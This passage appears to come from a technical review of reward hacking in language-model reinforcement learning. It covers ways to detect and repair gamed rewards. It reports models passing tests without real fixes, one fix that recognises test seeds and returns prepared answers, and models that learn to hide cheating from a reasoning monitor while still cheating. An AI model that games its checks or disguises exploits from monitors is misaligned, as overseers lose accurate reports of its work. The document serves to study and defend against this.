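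Jose and Stastny also tried to break the model's existing link between hacking and misalignment, using about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, but it became more misaligned when it learned to hack than it did without the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link instead. These results come from one model and one environment, and another language model judged the answers.

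Other attempts to reproduce the effect in 2026 had weaker results. Several open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families learned to hack reliably but became misaligned only in some runs, and mainly in the two staged scenarios. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned a wider range of exploits without hints and carried some of them over to unfamiliar coding tasks, but their scores on broader tests of misalignment hardly changed. Prompts that strongly condemned hacking during training might have taught the models to see themselves as disobedient, but even these did not produce the effect.

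These experiments used different models, exploits and training methods, so they can't show which difference explains the results. Documents or prompts that describe reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait and connect it with other bad behaviour. A model that discovers many exploits by itself may learn them only as separate tricks. Training the same model on the same exploits, with and without such descriptions, would test this explanation.

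## How can a gamed reward be detected?

Pan and colleagues could see their agents fail because they had written a true reward to compare with the proxy. Developers rarely have a true reward, but they can still test the proxy before training, watch for warning signs during training, and probe the finished policy.

### Before training

A designer can start by scoring scripts that don't attempt the task: one for each constant answer, one that answers at random, and one that uses only the prompt's length. In the running example, with 100 vulnerable pieces of code among 1,000, always answering "no" earns 0.90, always answering "yes" earns 0.10, and a coin flip earns 0.50. A trained policy should beat the best script by a clear margin. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.90 is about 0.01, so a score of 0.91 would be weak evidence that the policy does better than always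 answering "no".

The designer should also score a policy that does the task moderately well. The informed policy, which catches 70% of the vulnerable pieces and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, earns 0.88. The best script earns more, so the designer knows before any training that this reward is unsuitable.

The length script is included because superficial features can separate the classes. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) trained a simple classifier to detect vulnerable functions from word counts alone. The classifier reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul and 62.2% on Devign, two widely used datasets. The Devign result may be no better than always answering "vulnerable", which gives an F1 of 67% on balanced data. Always answering "vulnerable" would reach 86% only if three-quarters of the functions were vulnerable.

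The simplest script for testing an agent's reward does nothing. One such script passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, without solving any tasks. They recommend also running a scripted solver that does each task correctly. If the solver fails, the verifier may be rejecting good work.

Fixed scripts miss shortcuts that an agent could learn. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore trained a text-only model on the questions from visual benchmarks, without the images. They split each test set into parts, trained the model on all but one and tested it on the part left out. They repeated this for each part, so every question was answered by a model that had not trained on it.

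This training raised the text-only model's score from 24.2% to 29.5% on MMStar and from 25.5% to 39.1% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so VSI-Bench contained far more patterns that a model could learn without visual input. For example, more than half of the correct answers to its counting questions are "2". A model can also learn such patterns through ordinary training. When the researchers fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 separate questions made from the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

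When the verifier runs tests on code, a designer can ask a language model to look for ways to cheat them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with the aim of passing the tests without fixing the reported problem. Rajan then ran the patches that passed and the reference fix on further inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

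| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that differs from the reference | Tasks where it differs on a case described in the problem report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |

An attack may fail only because the attacker was weak. The last column is the more reliable guide to real faults, because two correct fixes can differ on cases the report never mentions. The comparison with the reference was still necessary, because when Rajan did not show Sonnet 5.5 the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" turned out to be that fix.

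Training exposes faults that even a careful audit misses. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents with collective rewards, describes audits before the run and 305 further fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. Some of these environments were broken, and others leaked answers, including one that exposed the correct fix in the project's version history.

### During training

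A collapse to the majority answer can be detected from the average reward for each class, but not from the overall average, which rises as the collapse proceeds. A policy that ignores the code and answers "yes" with probability t earns an average of t on vulnerable pieces and 1 − t on safe ones, so the two averages add up to 1. For the informed policy, they add up to 1.6. If the overall reward climbs from 0.50 to 0.90 while this sum stays at 1, the policy has learned nothing about the code.

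The distribution of answers is a cruder guide. If the share of "yes" answers falls towards zero, the agent may be gaming the reward, but a plausible share is little evidence that it isn't. A script that answered "yes" to a random 10% of cases would match a 10% base rate.

Developers using GRPO can also track the share of groups in which every output earns the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that the loss can keep moving and a run can look healthy even when such groups leave the model nothing to learn from. But the share also rises in successful training, as it did in *PAPO*. In a simulation described in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), it climbed towards 100%.

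Average accuracy alone does not show what share of groups should have identical rewards. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on half its prompts and 10% of the time on the rest, for an average of 50%. If every prompt had a 50% success rate, 12.5% of groups of four would have identical rewards, but the true figure is about 66%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proves that estimating the share from average accuracy always gives too low a figure when prompts differ in difficulty, and reports a measured share of 69% in one run with groups of four.

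Counting the all-correct and all-wrong groups separately for each class helps detect a gamed reward. Under the majority policy, every group of answers about safe code is all correct and every group about vulnerable code is all wrong. A policy that had mastered 90% of each class would have the same overall share of all-correct groups, but its failures would be spread over both classes. This breakdown is useful even with balanced batches because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, groups with identical rewards drop out, so equal numbers of cases do not guarantee an equal training signal from each class.

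A held-out measure, which the developer records but does not reward, gives the most direct warning. For example, the author of an informal 2026 forum report trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school maths problems and rewarded it only for putting its final answer inside the requested tags. Over 100 steps, format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000 while accuracy, the held-out measure, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the damage was visible by step 20, when compliance was 0.967 and accuracy 0.060. This was a single run of a very small model with a small evaluation set, so the exact figures matter less than the opposite directions of the two curves.

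A held-out measure has to be independent of the reward. In another run from the same report, the model earned a reward only for a correct answer inside the tags. Its score on that measure rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but the share of outputs with tags also rose, from 0.417 to 0.890. Among tagged outputs, accuracy rose only from about 24% to 30%, so formatting can account for roughly two-thirds of the apparent gain.

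For coding agents, hidden tests can serve as the held-out measure. *SpecBench* (2026) found that both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on hidden tests of realistic use. The paper calls this gap reward hacking. Some of it may be ordinary failure, though, since a weak model can write code that handles each feature separately but not all of them together.

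Some environments are designed to make a gamed reward easier to detect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) lets a model either solve an arithmetic puzzle or alter the program that tests its answer, and logs both the test result and whether the arithmetic is right. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) plants shortcuts whose use can be detected automatically. Such environments count exploits reliably, but only those their designers anticipated.

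### After training

Evaluators can test a trained policy by changing its input. Besides the majority and informed policies, a third "shortcut" policy could flag all code that handles memory buffers, whether or not the code is safe. If 70% of the vulnerable pieces and 10% of the safe ones handle buffers, the shortcut policy's hit rate, false-alarm rate and accuracy match the informed policy's. The table gives the expected results of three tests.

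| Test | Always "no" | Shortcut policy | Informed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy after shuffling the code between cases | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy at a 50% base rate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Minimal pairs: share correct minus share reversed | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Shuffling or hiding the input can show whether a policy uses it. In the shuffled test, each case keeps its label but gets another case's code. The majority policy's accuracy doesn't change, which shows that it never used the code. The other two policies lose 11 points, but the loss doesn't show which part of the code they used.

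Hiding the input is simpler, although a blank input may be so unlike the training data that the policy behaves oddly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) removed the images and videos from 522 visual reasoning tasks, which cut the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 53.6% to 6.6%. In three blind attempts at each task, the model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time, so most of the blind passes were probably lucky guesses. This benchmark is much harder to answer blind than the six benchmarks on which models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images.

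**Changing the base rate.** Balancing the data exposes the majority policy but not the shortcut policy. The shortcut policy scores 0.80, the same as the informed policy, because buffers are still more common in vulnerable code.

The two inputs in a **minimal pair** differ only in the fact that decides the correct answer, such as a function before and after a security fix. Usually either both versions handle buffers or neither does, so the shortcut policy gives them the same answer. The informed policy's reading of 0.60 is based on the assumption that it wrongly flags patched code no more often than other safe code. That may be optimistic, because patched code looks so similar to the vulnerable version.

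*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 language models on such pairs. For 37 of them, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 on the main set of pairs among the seven models tested through commercial interfaces, at 0.67, but it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got only 11% right. These results show that a model can get a respectable F1 even when its answers barely depend on the fix. They are not evidence of reward hacking, because Cichoń and Dmitruk did not train the models on a vulnerability reward.

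A model that fails this test may still represent the difference internally. For six open models, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations. On pairs of equal length, this classifier ranked the vulnerable version higher 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier based on the words in the code. The accuracy of the models' written verdicts ranged from chance to 57%.

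**Reading episodes.** Someone should also read a random sample of the episodes that earned a high reward. If 2% of them are exploits, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one; if 0.1% are, the chance is about 10%. The reader also has to recognise an exploit. Rajan checked 873 solutions that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding agent. On a case described in the problem report, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix. One model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and at least one of two reviewers rejected 10.5%. No person labelled them. One of the wrong fixes checked for the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a prepared table.

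### Language models as detectors

People read too slowly to check every episode, so developers increasingly use language models instead. These models read a transcript and estimate how likely it is to contain a hack, whereas the detectors of Pan and colleagues compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets, with 92,761 rows in total, into a common format. Their main results use only 5,021 responses from six of the datasets, and about half of those responses are labelled as hacks. They asked six models for the probability that a response was a hack and counted 50% or more as a flag. The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before the tests were complete. The table's ranking column gives the chance that a random hack gets a higher score than a random clean response.

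| Detector | Ranking | False alarms | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.2% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.0% | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.6% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.0% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.7% | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

MALT and TRACE contain long transcripts of agents using tools, which are closest to what a developer would monitor. The four stronger detectors were 11 to 16 points less accurate on these transcripts, mostly because they missed more hacks.

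Hacks are also much rarer in most real use than in this test. Based on its figures, Qwen 3.5 Flash catches about 90% of hacks overall. If 1% of transcripts contained a hack and its rates of missed hacks and false alarms stayed the same, only about one in five of the transcripts it flagged would contain one.

Further training did not reliably fix the weaknesses. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, repeating the process until each of the six had served as the test set. The average ranking score rose from 85.9% to 89.5%, but the score on one dataset fell from 86.9% to 72.9%. A model fine-tuned on free-form responses scored 99.7% on similar material but 44.5% on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. The model had apparently learned features of the datasets that did not carry over to other forms of hacking.

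The labels are another source of uncertainty. Quan and colleagues took them from the original datasets, and about three-quarters of the 5,021 responses come from datasets whose labels had been checked by a language model or not at all. People had checked the labels in MALT and TRACE, and the four stronger detectors agreed with those labels less often than with the others. Long transcripts may explain this, but the detectors may also be more likely to agree with labels that other models produced or that followed directly from an instruction to hack. The datasets differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. Many of the hacks were also written on request, and may be more obvious than those an agent would discover during training.

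### When the detector becomes part of the reward

A developer who trusts a detector may want to withhold the reward whenever it flags a hack. Suppose, as before, that an exploit passes the verifier with probability e and honest work with probability s. If the detector catches a share d of exploits and raises no false alarms, an exploit earns e(1 − d) on average. Training then discourages it only if

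$$d > 1 - \frac{s}{e}$$

With e = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the detector must catch more than 78% of exploits. On a harder task with s = 0.05, it must catch more than 94%.

A detector that catches 90% of exploits would therefore be good enough for the easier task if the exploits stayed the same. But if the agent occasionally disguises an exploit so that the detector catches it only 10% of the time, the disguised exploit earns an average reward of 0.81, about four times as much as honest work. Training then makes disguised exploits more common, so the detector raises fewer flags even as the agent hacks more often.

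In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its visible reasoning. With enough training, the model continued to cheat but stopped revealing its plans in that reasoning, which made the reasoning less useful as evidence.

A monitor that also reads the agent's actions has more evidence. In *RH-Detect*, removing the reasoning from transcripts lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's ranking score only from 97.7% to 95.0%. But the agents in those transcripts had not trained against this monitor, so they had no incentive to disguise their actions.

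Judge models that score the quality of responses can also be exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gave judge models biases, such as a preference for certain words or for responses that praise themselves. Models trained on those judges' scores learned to exploit both biases. The biased score kept rising while an unbiased score levelled off or fell. Hacking did not occur in two other settings, and where it did, it began at widely varying points in training, so a short trial run could miss it.

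One way to check a judge during training is to edit the policy's outputs and score them again. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a stress test that compares how much the score changes when the formatting is changed and when the content is damaged. If the score responds strongly to formatting and weakly to content, a rise in the score is poor evidence of better answers.

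The number of detected hacks is also hard to interpret once detection affects the reward. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi describes a grader that sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, and reports that their logged share stayed below 2% throughout training. This low share could mean that hacking was rare or that the remaining hacks were hard to recognise. A second detector that didn't affect the reward would help distinguish these explanations, especially if it relied on different evidence.

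## How can the reward be repaired?

Stricter protection of the scoring files stopped many of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark, but it would not stop the majority policy, which gets its reward without touching the verifier. To remove that policy, a designer has to change what is rewarded. That change makes a different policy optimal, and the new policy may have its own faults.

### Weighting the rare answer

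One repair makes the rare cases count for more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification* uses the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{rare case, correct answer} \\ -1 & \text{rare case, wrong answer} \\ +\lambda & \text{common case, correct answer} \\ -\lambda & \text{common case, wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. The paper recommends setting λ to the number of rare cases divided by the number of common ones. With 100 vulnerable pieces of code and 900 safe ones, that is 1/9.

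| Policy | Points from vulnerable code | Points from safe code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Informed policy | +40 | +80 | 120 |

With this choice of λ, the total reward for N cases is 2Nb(h − f), where b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The reward therefore ranks policies exactly as balanced accuracy does. Both constant policies have h = f, so they now receive zero reward.

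The weight need not be exact. If a false alarm loses λ times as many points as a miss, Elkan's rule makes "yes" the better answer when the chance of a vulnerability exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 10% at λ = 1/9. Following the alarm is therefore the best policy for any λ between 1/27 and 7/9. Below 1/27, always answering "yes" earns more. At λ = 1/30, for example, it gets 70 points, compared with 64 for the informed policy.

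In the paper's experiments, the recommended weight gave the best results among values from a twentieth of the class ratio to 20 times it. The main measure was the G-mean, the square root of the product of the hit rate and the share of common cases classified correctly. A policy that always gives the same answer scores zero. The G-mean also treats the two classes as equally important, which gives this weight an advantage regardless of how harmful each kind of error is.

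One test used film reviews, with one positive review for every 50 negative ones in training:

| Method | G-mean |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.034 |
| Repeating rare cases | 0.343 |
| Moving the decision threshold after training | 0.355 |
| Discarding common cases | 0.510 |
| Weighting errors in the loss | 0.559 |
| Reinforcement learning with the weighted reward | 0.682 |

On one set of images with an even rarer class, however, the weighted reward scored lower (0.890) than moving the threshold (0.901). The reinforcement-learning method also ended the episode whenever the agent misclassified a rare case, and the paper does not measure how much this contributed to its score. Ending an episode is a penalty only if the agent expects to gain points from the remaining cases. An agent that expected to lose points would benefit from making a mistake deliberately, much as some gridworld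 agents benefited from walking into the water.

### Too many alarms

A weighted reward can also make the agent flag too many pieces. Suppose 150 of the 840 pieces without an alarm show some faint sign of trouble, and 18 of these (12%) are vulnerable. Since 12% is above the 10% threshold, the agent earns more by flagging all 150. It then raises 310 alarms instead of 160, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 44% to 28%. Accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.77, while balanced accuracy rises slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82.

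Whether this is a fault depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A weight of 1/9 means counting a miss as nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is only three times as harmful, λ should be 1/3, which raises the threshold to 25%, so the agent no longer flags the faint signs. The ratio of rare to common cases doesn't measure harm, so it is a poor basis for the weight unless the goal is balanced accuracy.

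Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training*, extended the method to more than two classes by making each class's weight inversely proportional to its size, so that every class contributes equally to the total. With five classes, a perfect policy earns five units, while a policy that always gives the same answer loses three, whichever answer it chooses.

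Yang and colleagues tested a two-class version on hospital patients, predicting who had COVID-19. At the default threshold, this version had a lower F1 than some models that caught fewer than 61% of the infections but correctly cleared more than 93% of the other patients. Many false alarms lower F1, so one would expect this pattern from a model that flags patients too readily. For their main results, they reset the threshold so that the models caught 90% of infections. This correction requires a score for each patient, so it can't be applied to a policy that outputs only "yes" or "no".

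Balanced sampling has the same optimum as the weight of 1/9, because equal numbers of cases also give the classes equal influence. It therefore produces the same excess of alarms when the policy runs at the real base rate. Yang and colleagues add that repeating rare cases encourages a model to memorise them, and that discarding common ones wastes data.

### Class weights in GRPO

For language models trained with standard GRPO, class weights inside the reward have no effect. All the outputs in a group answer the same prompt, so they share one class and one weight, and normalising the advantage within the group cancels that weight. Balanced sampling still works because it changes how many groups of each class the model trains on.

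*VULPO* gets around this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by two weights:

$$A_i = w_{\text{label}} \cdot w_{\text{sample}} \cdot (r_i - \text{mean}(r))$$

The label weight is above 1 for vulnerable code. The sample weight is larger when fewer of the model's outputs for that prompt are correct, and is close to 1 when about half are.

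The training data are balanced, so the label weight is not there to compensate for a low base rate. It compensates for the extra difficulty of a "yes", which must identify the actual vulnerability to count as correct. If the model does so with probability c when the code is vulnerable, and every "yes" on safe code counts as wrong, a label weight w changes the earlier threshold of 1/(1 + c) to

$$p > \frac{1}{1+cw}$$

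With c = 0.25, a weight of 4 lowers the threshold from 80% to 50%. But c should rise as the model learns, so a fixed weight that is right at the start of training can be too high by the end. Once c reaches 0.5, the same weight puts the threshold at 33%, and the model has an incentive to report vulnerabilities it thinks are unlikely to be real.

*VULPO* reports that performance was worse when the label weight was too low or too high. It attributes the worse performance at high weights to the model concentrating on a narrow set of highly rewarded patterns. An ablation separates the two weights. P-Pass@1 is the pairwise measure used earlier, and P-Pass@8 is the percentage of pairs that the model gets right in at least one of eight attempts.

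| Weights used | P-Pass@1 | P-Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.91% | 44.87% |
| Label only | 20.58% | 47.21% |
| Sample only | 20.13% | 46.19% |
| Both | 22.60% | 53.91% |

The label weight alone adds 0.67 percentage points to P-Pass@1 and the sample weight alone adds 0.22, but together they add 2.69. The test set has 985 pairs, so the standard error of each P-Pass@1 score could be as large as 1.3 points. With only one score for each version, the small separate gains may be noise. It is also unclear why the combination should do so much better.

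The other parts of the reward also reduce the gain from guessing. A correct verdict earns 0.4, locating the relevant code up to 0.2 more, and explaining the cause up to another 0.4. A wrong verdict subtracts 0.4 and ends the scoring. A lucky guess with a worthless explanation therefore earns 0.4 instead of 1. On balanced data, always answering "safe" without a valid reason averages zero.

After reinforcement learning, the model found the target vulnerability in 28.0% of attempts on vulnerable code, up from 17.3% before. It also wrongly reported that vulnerability in 11.6% of attempts on patched code, up from 5.4%. Training had made the model better at telling the two versions apart, but also more likely to report the vulnerability whether or not it was present.

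Both the sample weights and the judge create new ways to exploit the reward. The sample weight magnifies a rare success on a hard prompt, even if that success is a lucky guess or a mistake by the judge. To check whether the model had learned to exploit its judge, the researchers rescored the final model with a judge from another model family. P-Pass@1 barely changed, from 22.60% to 22.32%. The two judges could still make the same mistakes, but the result makes it unlikely that the gain came from quirks of the first judge.

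### Paying for honest confidence

Another repair asks the model how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the success reward:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p − 2pq + q². The expected reward is therefore

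$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (p - 2pq + q^2) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when the model states its true confidence, q = p. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model always earns more from an answer that is more likely to be correct. It cannot gain by choosing a worse answer whose chance of being correct is easier to predict.

In the running example, the best answer after an alarm is still "no", because it has a 56% chance of being right. But the model should now state a confidence of 56% after an alarm and 96% otherwise. A reviewer could use those numbers to find the same 160 suspicious pieces that the informed policy flags. A model that states these confidences would earn 0.832 per case, compared with 0.810 for always answering "no" with 90% confidence. The reward now favors using the code, but only slightly, so a model could still settle on a constant confidence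 before it learns to do so.

The success term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so the model can get the maximum reward by leaving the answer blank and stating zero confidence.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule, so reporting q = p is still optimal, but the expected reward then becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

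| Chance that the answer is correct | Success plus Brier | Brier alone | Success plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic version of the reward, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct earns more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

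The general condition follows from how the honest reward changes with p. Let S(q, z) be the penalty and m the reward for a correct answer. Since honest confidence already minimises the expected penalty, a small change in q has no first-order effect on it, and the derivative of the best expected reward with respect to p is

$$m - [S(p,1) - S(p,0)]$$

A more likely answer always earns at least as much expected reward if the bracketed term never exceeds m. For the Brier score, that term is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so m = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite m is enough. A larger m still reduces the problem. With m = 5, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more only when the best real answer has less than about a 2% chance of being correct.

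Damani and colleagues tested the prediction on a small guessing game. The model was given up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the Brier version predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, while the one trained with the logarithmic version gave the invalid answer almost every time and got none right.

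The main experiments used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The training data omitted some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would face real uncertainty. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
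|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Success reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Success plus Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Success plus logarithmic | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 test questions, the difference between 63.0% and 62.1% is well within sampling error, so improving calibration reduced accuracy little or not at all. The Brier penalty alone produced the collapse that the formula predicts, along with perfect calibration. The logarithmic version did not collapse here. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. One possible reason is that the model had a high chance of success on more of these questions than in the guessing game.

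The model trained on success alone stated a confidence above 90% for nearly every answer, and its confidence was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its high confidence made it look well calibrated on a dataset where it happened to be right about 90% of the time. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from changing the reward.

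The improvement was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.23. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. Using a second model trained to judge confidence came fairly close to RLCR's performance, but this approach requires running two models.

Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The calibration error was 0.31, because this reward trains a model only to judge whether its confidence is above or below 50%. A model can also stop improving once it learns to abstain on hard questions, because it no longer attempts them.

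### When the training method undoes the scoring rule

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast maximises the expected reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, as in the earlier forecasting example.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a Polymarket forecaster trained with a Brier reward. With standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, including some at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were in those ranges. Damani and colleagues left out the division for the same reason, so their results do not show how well RLCR would work with standard GRPO.

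Removing the division led some outputs to switch between English and Chinese and others to contain gibberish. The Brier reward depends only on the final number, so it does not directly reward readable text. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations, and a possible bonus for the quality of the explanation. In a longer run with these safeguards, 13.1% of forecasts were at the extremes and some ungrammatical phrases remained. Each added term is also another proxy that a model could learn to satisfy without serving the term's purpose.

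On 1,265 later questions, their version of GRPO without the division had a Brier score of 0.192 and a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 for the untrained model. Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151, so the trained model was still less accurate than the market.

A forecasting reward must also specify what happens when the model gives no forecast. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches for evidence before it forecasts. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score for a forecast and 0.55 for failing to submit one. A 50% forecast always receives 0.75, so the model could not gain by withholding a forecast. The share of questions it answered with a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

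Training improved the model's calibration, and Afifi and colleagues emphasise that the trained model beat four leading commercial models. However, its Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. The test questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market itself scored 0.189.

### Rewarding progress without paying for circles

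Designers add shaping rewards when success comes too rarely for an agent to learn from it. But the agent may learn to collect those rewards instead of succeeding, as in the boat race, where it circled to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished.

Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards its goal without penalising it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start. If the reward were 1 point per metre gained, a circle that took the bicycle 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back would earn 10 points, and the agent could repeat it until the episode ended.

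Charging the agent for every metre it loses would remove this profit. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell generalised the idea as potential-based shaping, which Booth and colleagues cite as a way to shape a reward without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

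$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same.

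Two details can make the reward exploitable again. First, if the designer leaves out γ and gives a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while still discounting later rewards, the agent can again gain by circling. With γ = 0.99, moving 10 metres closer and then straight back earns 10 − 9.9, or 0.1 points. Second, if a time limit ends the episode while the potential is not zero, the agent can gain by finishing in a high-potential state, even if it never reaches the goal.

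Potential-based shaping also preserves a bad optimum. A vulnerability detector gives one answer and stops, so its extra reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the code it was given. Every possible answer receives the same extra reward, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean reward. The majority policy therefore remains optimal if it was optimal before shaping.

### Repair by trial and error

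Most designers find their repairs by trial and error. In a survey of 24 reinforcement-learning experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. The same researchers asked 30 participants to design a reward for a hungry and thirsty agent in a small grid. Participants could have used the true measure, 1 point for each step on which the agent was fed, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it, but 97% added shaping anyway.

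Some of this shaping led to the endless drinking described earlier. A potential that was higher when the agent was not thirsty would have prevented this, because it adds reward when the agent drinks and subtracts it when the agent becomes thirsty again.

Whether a reward worked also depended on the layout. The world was small enough for Booth and colleagues to compute the best policy for each submitted reward directly. 83% of the rewards led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only an easy layout would therefore have missed the problem.

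A reward can also work with one training method and fail with another, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting the reward. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards with different settings of the same algorithm. One of these rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent stayed fed for roughly 43 to 51 of the 200 steps per episode, averaged over training, compared with about 2 to 10 steps with a factor of 0.99. Across all 5,196 rewards, the rankings under the two discount factors were almost unrelated.

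Of the 30 participants in the experiment with people, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Of those 22, 15 (68%) overfitted their reward. One of them tried a reward with which a standard algorithm kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, then submitted another with which the same algorithm kept it fed for only 0.2 steps.

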